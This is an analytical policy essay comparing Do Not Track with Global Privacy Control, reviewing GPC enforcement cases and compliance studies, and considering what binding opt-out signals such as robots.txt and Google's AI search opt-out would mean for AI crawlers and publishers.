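A site that can read either Do Not Track (DNT) or Global Privacy Control (GPC) can easily read the other. But California requires many businesses to obey GPC, while no American law ever required anyone to obey DNT. Comparing them is therefore the closest thing on the web to a test of what legal backing adds to a signal, although they also differ in other ways.

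### How Do Not Track failed

W3C formed a working group in 2011 to turn DNT into a standard. Its members included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates, who couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant. Advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's activity across different websites. Advertising companies were willing to stop targeting ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring how well ads worked. Under the advertising companies' definition, someone who had looked at kettles on one site would no longer see kettle ads on a news site, but an ad company could still record both visits.

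Another dispute began in 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would then express Microsoft's choice, not the user's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the DNT standard, took a similar view and wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server program, ignore DNT from that browser. Microsoft could reply that most people never change their settings, so leaving DNT off by default also makes a choice for them. Money probably mattered as much as the principle, because ad companies could afford to honor a signal that few people sent, but not one from nearly every user of a major browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

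Companies had no legal duty to comply with DNT. From 2014, California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could satisfy the law by stating that it ignored it. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes DNT's low adoption to the lack of a legal duty. The dispute over what DNT meant probably contributed, since even a willing company couldn't be sure what to stop doing. The main advertising industry group left the talks in 2013, and W3C closed the working group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment.

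### How Global Privacy Control became binding

GPC invokes a right that the law already defines, so it doesn't need its own definition of tracking. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), residents can stop a business from selling their personal information or "sharing" it, which means passing it on for ads based on their activity across different sites and services. The law mainly covers businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue and those that trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians.

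Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, describe how the opt-out is supposed to reach advertisers. If the subscriber turns on GPC:

1. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request and sets a value that scripts on the page can read.
2. The newspaper's software records the opt-out, often in a "privacy string", a short code meant for advertising companies. In one older format, "1YYN" means that the person has opted out.
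3. The advertising companies' software reads the string, and the companies stop using the data for their own purposes.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) sets out the state's rules and planned changes to them. A business has to treat the signal as a valid opt-out for the browser or device and, if it knows who the person is, for their account too. If the signal conflicts with a setting on the business's own site, the signal prevails unless the person then consents to the sale. If a known customer who once sent the signal later visits without it, the business can't treat that as consent. AI companies have no comparable rules for training preferences that conflict or go missing.

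Other states soon followed California. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists four states that legally required businesses to respect GPC in November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten by the end of that year, but includes states whose laws accept a similar signal instead.

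Colorado also settled when a default counts as a user's choice. Under the state rules quoted in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026), a browser that comes with a device can't send the signal by default, but installing a browser marketed as opting people out counts as choosing to opt out. Internet Explorer 10 came with Windows 8, so its default would have broken these rules.

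Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo have Global Privacy Control built in, and California will require every browser to include it from 2027, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). Browsers will have to offer a setting that people can turn on, but they won't have to turn it on by default, as Microsoft did with Do Not Track.

On December 4, 2026, the state privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, proposed stricter rules for websites. They would recognize GPC by name and require businesses to honor the signal before loading tracking technology. The agency is taking comments until January 20, 2027 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

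### Penalties from Sephora to Polaris

California's attorney general brought the best-known early case in 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, list several of the cases that followed, and the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) adds one against Lyft:

| Year | Company | Penalty | What went wrong |
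|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Didn't process GPC signals or disclose its data sales |
| 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Kept sharing health-related browsing data after people opted out |
| 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Kept tracking people despite opt-out signals |
| 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Didn't apply opt-outs to all of a customer's devices and services |
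| 2026 | Lyft | $1.8 million | Offered no way to opt out in its app |
| 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 in California, $150,000 in Minnesota | Ran trackers that ignored GPC |

Not all of these cases depended on a browser signal. Lyft's, for example, concerned its app. Other recent opt-out cases did not depend on one either, including one in which FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* links that payment to a failure to offer customers any opt-out.

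California and Minnesota jointly investigated Polaris, which makes snowmobiles and other vehicles, and issued separate orders. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026) describes the case as the first action under Minnesota's privacy law. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, explains that some of Polaris's trackers passed visitors' data to other companies, so California counted at least five violations for each affected visit. Polaris didn't admit liability.

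The fine is small for Polaris, which sells billions of dollars' worth of vehicles a year. The other terms may be a bigger burden. The company has to review its trackers every quarter for three years, and an officer or director has to certify compliance annually.

Any one site that ignores GPC is still unlikely to be penalized. In April 2024, Hausladen and colleagues found 1,598 sites where every privacy string failed to register the signal. California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint sweep in 2025, but few GPC penalties are publicly known. If companies respond to the chance of a penalty as drivers do, enforcement so far has been a fairly weak test of the law.

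### What sites did when they received the signal

Hausladen and colleagues visited 11,708 popular American sites in three rounds, using a network address in Los Angeles. Their software read each site's privacy strings, sent a GPC signal, reloaded the page and read the strings again. A site counted as compliant only if every string it used showed an opt-out.

| | December 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
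|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that appeared to sell or share data and used a privacy string | 3,226 | 3,402 | 3,566 |
| Opted the visitor out in every string | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| Opted the visitor out in none | 46% | 45% | 45% |

These percentages leave out most of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, because only about a third of them used any of the strings. If the April figure covered all 9,760 such sites, it would fall to 17 percent. That would understate compliance, since some of those sites were probably exempt from the law and others may have honored GPC without using a string. Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the researchers, also helped design GPC, but the team published its code and list of sites, so others can check the results.

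Compliance depended heavily on the software a site used. In April 2024, 68 percent of sites with a cookie from OneTrust, which sells ready-made consent software, recorded the opt-out. Only 15 percent recorded it in the relevant parts of a newer, more complicated string. Raptive, an advertising management company, checked for GPC in a file that ran too late on a visitor's first page. This error affected 192 sites in the sample, and correcting it would have raised the 15 percent to 36 percent without any change in the legal duties of the companies behind those sites.

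Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 sites from California in late 2025 and traced what happened to the GPC signal after sites received it. About 47 percent of sites with a privacy string set it to opt-out when they received GPC. But in visits without an opt-out, 82.7 percent of the advertising companies never received a string, so they had no standard way to learn a visitor's choice. Many sites loaded somewhat less advertising code after an opt-out, though very few removed it entirely. These figures don't show how many companies broke the law, because an advertising company may lawfully handle data on a site's behalf even after an opt-out.

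PYMNTS reports that the auditing company webXray alleged "industrial-scale noncompliance" with GPC. *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations. The academic studies are better evidence, and they show that about half of the sites with privacy strings fail at the first step.

### The two signals on the same sites

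Dawoud and colleagues sent DNT and GPC to the same sites in mid-2025, from a computer in California. They compared 552 sites whose owners were subject to the CCPA with 363 whose owners weren't, such as nonprofits and government agencies, and counted the cookies each site set.

The sites' privacy policies suggest that the law matters. Of the policies from companies subject to the CCPA, 28.7 percent promised to honor GPC and 0.2 percent refused. For DNT, 2.1 percent promised to honor it and 33.5 percent refused.

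The cookie counts are harder to interpret. DNT reduced advertising cookies by 38 percent and GPC by 56 percent, and Dawoud and colleagues conclude that some sites still respect DNT. But blocking third-party cookies in the browser reduced the total number of cookies by 33 percent, almost as much as DNT's 37 percent, although only 4 percent of the cookies belonged to third-party domains. Something other than the settings, such as ordinary variation between visits, may have lowered the counts.

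The clearest difference was in advertising cookies set by outside companies:

| Browser setting | Reduction on sites subject to the CCPA | Reduction on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Block third-party cookies | 1% | 20% |
| DNT | 8% | 23% |
| GPC | 41% | 34% |

GPC reduced cookies by 33 percentage points more than DNT did on sites subject to the law, but by only 11 points more on exempt sites. This difference is roughly what legal backing would produce, and a general problem with the cookie counts wouldn't easily explain it. But the two groups contain different kinds of organizations, and the researchers visited the sites only once. GPC may have reduced cookies on exempt sites because they use the same consent software as sites the law covers.

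A company's promise to honor GPC did not guarantee that it would set fewer advertising cookies. Among 110 companies that made the promise and set such cookies both with and without the signal, 39 percent set no fewer when they received it. This figure overstates the failure rate because it excludes companies that stopped setting advertising cookies altogether.

### Enforcement over time and across states

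Compliance rose after enforcement began, but how much enforcement contributed is unclear. An earlier study cited by Hausladen and colleagues found that 12 percent of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. Hausladen and colleagues found that 44 percent did by December 2023. The two studies used different samples and methods, and between the two dates California strengthened its law and consent software improved.

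California began enforcing its strengthened law on March 29, 2024. The overall compliance rate was 43 percent in the crawl before that date and 45 percent in the crawl after it. Forty-one newspaper sites owned by Lee Enterprises opted visitors out in February but not in December or April, so a two-point change may reflect a few publishers' software.

For the older privacy string, the rate was 44 percent in April 2024 and 47 percent in August 2025, when Aziz and Wilson sent their GPC signals. Their crawl came before the cases against Tractor Supply, Disney and Polaris. Repeating it now would help show whether those cases changed anything.

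No known study compares GPC compliance between states with and without a legal duty, but companies can treat states differently. When Hausladen and colleagues switched off their California address, they saw privacy strings for the state they were in. According to Dawoud and colleagues, *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found more opt-out links when sites were visited from California. Senator Ron Wyden has asked several state regulators to pursue companies that selectively ignore opt-outs, according to Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*.

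A researcher could test this by visiting the same sites on the same day from Colorado and from a state with no such law. If sites honored GPC equally often in both, companies would probably be applying one policy nationwide. A large gap would be much better evidence that the law changes what sites do than a comparison of different years.

### From browsers to crawlers

GPC's signal goes to a website with a domain name, usually run by a company with customers in the state. A regulator can load the page, watch the trackers and write to the company. With robots.txt, the website publishes the signal, and the visitor receiving it might be impossible to identify. The GPC results therefore apply best to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which publish their crawlers' names and sell products where regulators can reach them. They give little reason to expect a law to change the behavior of an anonymous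 scraper on rented servers abroad.

A legal duty would probably increase compliance among known companies, but many might still not comply fully if penalties were only occasional. The GPC rate may be a poor guide to the exact level of compliance, because thousands of websites have to configure GPC correctly, while a crawler's operator needs only one check in its software.

Site owners can detect violations more easily than browser users can, because forbidden fetches show up in their server logs. But a newspaper can't see an AI company train on its article, just as a subscriber can't see an advertising company sell a record of their visit.

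An AI company that buys scraped text may never receive the newspaper's refusal, just as many advertisers never receive the subscriber's opt-out. A duty that applied only to the first company to fetch a page would not cover companies that buy the text from it.

Nearly the same argument over defaults applies to AI permission signals. Cloudflare refused AI training on behalf of millions of domains, and some hosting companies write robots.txt for their customers. An AI company could object, as advertisers did to Microsoft, that such a refusal isn't the site owner's choice. Colorado's rule suggests counting a refusal if the owner picked a service advertised as blocking AI, but not if the refusal merely came with the hosting. Publishers might reasonably prefer a rule that protects owners who never open the settings page.

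A law would also need to define the uses that a site can refuse. GPC's terms "sale" and "sharing" are defined in a statute, but if lawmakers made AI signals binding without defining "AI use", the courts would have to decide what it covers.

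## Whether obedience should be compulsory, and for whom

As long as obeying a permission signal is voluntary, companies that obey it can lose business to those that don't. Suppose two companies sell AI assistants and the newspaper refuses both. The assistant that obeys can't tell its users much about the school budget, while the other can, so its users have a reason to switch. If the law required both to obey, neither would lose customers to the other for obeying.

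A legal duty to obey signals might also keep more of the web open. If crawlers ignore their signals, owners can add logins and network blocks, but these also keep out visitors they want. TollBit's customers were already turning away far more bots in 2025 than a year earlier. Owners who could rely on a signal would have less reason to add these barriers, but many would probably keep some of them because a law wouldn't stop scrapers that nobody can identify.

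Some publishers want the law to go further and treat silence as a refusal. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the Music Publishers Association asked the UK's competition regulator to make Google get explicit consent before using content for AI. This would help the many owners who have never edited their robots.txt, but Google would have to get permission from every site it wanted to use.

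### A text file with the force of law

The main argument against a general duty to obey is that it would let private owners make rules for everyone without giving a reason. Public authorities post most road signs, engineers are supposed to justify them, and in New York it is illegal to put up an imitation. By contrast, a shop could use a binding robots.txt to ban price comparison, and a company under investigation could use one to stop reporters from collecting its old press releases.

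*Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (Hinfey, 2026) makes a similar case against the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, which would count ignoring robots.txt against a company that scrapes personal data to train AI. Hinfey warns that they would give large platforms a "de facto legal veto". A social network could forbid everyone else to collect its users' posts while training its own AI on them or licensing them to chosen partners.

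Hinfey is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells web scraping tools and would probably lose business if robots.txt became binding. The point about platforms is still good, because such a refusal may protect the platform's commercial position more than its users' privacy. Users also usually have no say over the platform's robots.txt, and may have wanted their posts to spread.

Hinfey also argues, less convincingly, that because the board says a missing robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent, the presence of one can't amount to a prohibition. But a "no camping" sign can forbid camping in a field, even though a field without a sign isn't an invitation to camp.

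The objection to private rule-making is weaker when the owner already has a right to refuse. A newspaper that reserves its own articles from AI training under EU law is exercising its copyright, and it uses the signal to tell companies so. A duty to obey every line of robots.txt would need a much stronger justification, because it could stop people from collecting facts that nobody owns.

### Exemptions and their loopholes

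A general duty to obey the signals would need exemptions for at least some public-interest uses. The most developed proposal is for research. EU law already lets research organizations mine text even when the copyright holder has opted out. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the widely used open licenses, wants a broader exception that contracts and technical barriers can't override. Its submission to the European Commission, *Key Issues* (2026), also proposes allowing partnerships with companies and letting researchers share their datasets so that others can reproduce the results.

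Researchers can reasonably want these things, but together they could create a way around a refusal. An AI company could fund a university project that collects the newspaper's archive and publishes it as a dataset, then train a commercial model on the dataset. Lawmakers could close most of this gap by exempting the research but not later commercial training.

Archives have a similar problem. They need to be able to keep pages that an owner would prefer people to forget, but an AI company could download the whole collection. An archive could attach the owner's refusal to each copy, or let people read pages without offering bulk downloads. The second option is safer for publishers but would hinder historians who want to search thousands of pages at once.

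The law could exempt accessibility software from obeying permission signals when it converts a page into speech, larger text or simpler language. Because almost any AI assistant can do this, a company might relabel its summarizer as an accessibility tool. To limit this, the law could require the software to work only for the person who opened the page and to keep no copy. Deciding whether summaries qualify would be harder, because a short, plain summary may be what makes a page accessible to some people with cognitive disabilities.

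Journalists often need information from the sites with the most reason to refuse them, such as a shop suspected of showing different prices to different customers. If journalists had to register for an exemption from obeying permission signals, the government could decide who counted as a journalist. A public-interest defense would avoid that, but a market research firm could start a newsletter and try to use the same defense. News publishers might ask for both a duty to obey the signals and an exemption from it.

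If many sites admit Googlebot and refuse unfamiliar crawlers, a binding robots.txt would make it illegal for a new search engine to build an index like Google's. An exemption for small crawlers would help, but a large AI company could hire one to collect pages. Lawmakers could instead make a refusal binding only when it bars a use, such as AI training, for everyone. A newspaper could still license its archive to one AI company by contract, but it couldn't use the law to keep out one search engine while admitting another.

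The natural exemption for an agent acting for one user would cover fetching a page that the person is waiting to read. A company might then describe all its fetching as user requests and store the pages to reuse for other people. To prevent this, the exemption could cover using a page only to answer the person who asked. The exemption would be difficult to apply to an agent that visits twenty shops while its user is asleep.

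All these exemptions depend on checking who is claiming them and what they do afterwards. A signed request can show which organization runs a bot, but not whether it keeps the pages. Creative Commons supports better bot identification with safeguards for privacy and public-interest uses, but doesn't want deceptive bots to exploit those safeguards.

### When refusing costs a site its readers

A binding signal is of little use to a site owner if sending it harms the site's place in search results. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that until 2026 a site couldn't leave these features without damaging its place in Search. The "nosnippet" tag kept a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removed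 the ordinary excerpt under its link. Google-Extended covers training for the models behind these features but didn't control whether a site's content could appear in them.

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google alone. It imposed the first of them on June 3, 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google has to let publishers stop content collected for search from being used to train or ground its generative AI. It can't downrank sites that refuse, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere.

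The rules cover what Google shows to people in the UK. Most took effect on December 3, 2026, but Google has until March 3, 2027, to let publishers refuse the use of individual pages for grounding in AI search features.

On the day of the UK decision, Google began testing an opt-out switch in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says the company will offer the switch worldwide after testing. A site that opts out gets no links or traffic from the AI features, but Google doesn't use the choice to rank ordinary results. The switch doesn't affect training, which has a separate control.

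The CMA's explanation of its decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), reports that Google opposed page-level controls, arguing that they would require constant recrawling and confuse users. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. The CMA didn't require separate controls for training and grounding outside search. Google had objected to these because publishers could take the traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible.

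Many publishers, and Cloudflare, wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A newspaper could then have refused the AI crawler in robots.txt and checked its own server log for violations. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more expensive, since Googlebot alone makes roughly half of all web crawls. It also pointed out that Google could still pass pages between its own systems, so a regulator would have to monitor those systems either way. Publishers would still have had some evidence of their own, though.

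Publishers also objected to an exception that lets Google use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose owners have opted out. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets. This is a fair answer if the concern is Google's advantage over its competitors, but it doesn't help an owner who wants the opt-out respected.

### Whether publishers can afford to opt out

Suppose Google sends the newspaper 50,000 visits a month, 3,000 of them from links in AI answers. If the newspaper opts out, it loses the 3,000. It gains readers only if people who would have read the summary click an ordinary link instead. But if a local television station has also covered the school budget, Google can still write the summary from the station's report. Opting out therefore makes most sense for a publisher with stories that nobody else has.

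Publishers can't yet do this calculation with real numbers. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal found that Google's reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked. The UK rules require Google to provide click data too.

A site that opts out could also lose some placements that don't look like AI features. NewzDash, which sells visibility tracking to publishers, found that when Google showed its Top Stories box for trending American news searches, the box was inside an AI Overview 15.5 percent of the time. Its chief executive expects sites that opt out to disappear from those boxes. Google hadn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hadn't published its sample size.

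Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, argue that AI Overviews harm competition by diverting traffic, which an opt-out doesn't stop. They recommended that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) adopt mandatory licensing instead. Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at Bauer Media, considers the right to refuse almost unusable, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but says it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if needed.

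The European Commission also opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment or a chance to refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). In July 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what their decision would depend on. Their answers could determine the outcome, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If most publishers wouldn't dare to use the opt-out, Google will have trouble arguing that it solved the problem.

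The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishing and marketing groups submitted a complaint. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The case could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

Turkey is still investigating, but its interim order of October 8 already requires Google to let news publishers refuse AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. Google's terms must also reflect the economic value of the publishers' content, a requirement that goes further than the UK rules. Rijo (2026) points out in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that the announcement gives no deadline or technical method.

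### Which remedy, and for which companies

| Remedy | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory duty | The European Data Protection Board's draft comes close for personal data; TollBit wants a law requiring bots to identify themselves | Zyte |
| A public list of accepted signals | European Commission | Disruptive Competition Project |
| A registry of refused works | A study for the Commission; Creative Commons | The UK government shelved a plan that might have included one |
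| Duties on large operators only | CMA; many publishers, who want stricter terms | Google |

A list or registry doesn't compel anyone to obey. In the EU, either could clarify the copyright duties AI companies already have, but in a country without such duties, it would only make requests easier to find.

Participants disagreed about the Commission's list at a first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade group's policy blog. The blog complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations, and it rejects all seven candidate formats. One format would attach a refusal to the record of where an image came from. Websites often strip such records, and the blog warns that adding identity data to them could endanger journalists and whistleblowers.

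The Disruptive Competition Project would rather improve robots.txt through the IETF. That would suit the large AI companies, whose crawlers already read the file and whose employees help write the drafts. French publishers developed TDMRep, one of the formats the Project criticizes most. Both sides seem to prefer the standards they have the most influence over, which is a good reason for the Commission to include both in the discussions.

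A registry would help most with copies. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes a proposal based on digital fingerprints, which are codes that software calculates from the content. The freelancer could register the fingerprint of the newspaper's front-page photograph. An AI company would calculate fingerprints for the images it had collected and leave out any that matched, even if another website had renamed the file or removed its metadata.

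The registry wouldn't decide who owns a work, so it would need a way to handle people who register other people's photographs. It also wouldn't help a shop that wants to control what agents do on its site. The UK considered a "do not train" registry as part of its 2024 plan for a copyright exception. It shelved the plan after objections, including that opting out across many platforms and copies would burden individuals and small businesses.

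Duties on large operators avoid many of the problems with exemptions, because university projects and new search engines would usually be too small to be covered. Regulators can also find large operators and demand their records. Google complains that the UK rules could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals, and the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, has warned of two tiers of obligations. The CMA answers that its rules address Google's position in search and that copyright policy is a separate matter.

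That justifies special rules on the link between search and AI answers, but not a duty on Google alone to obey training refusals, since OpenAI can train on the newspaper's articles without running the dominant search engine. Such a duty would make more sense if it applied to every large commercial AI developer. It would also have to cover pages bought from suppliers, because otherwise a large company could pay a small scraper to ignore the refusal.
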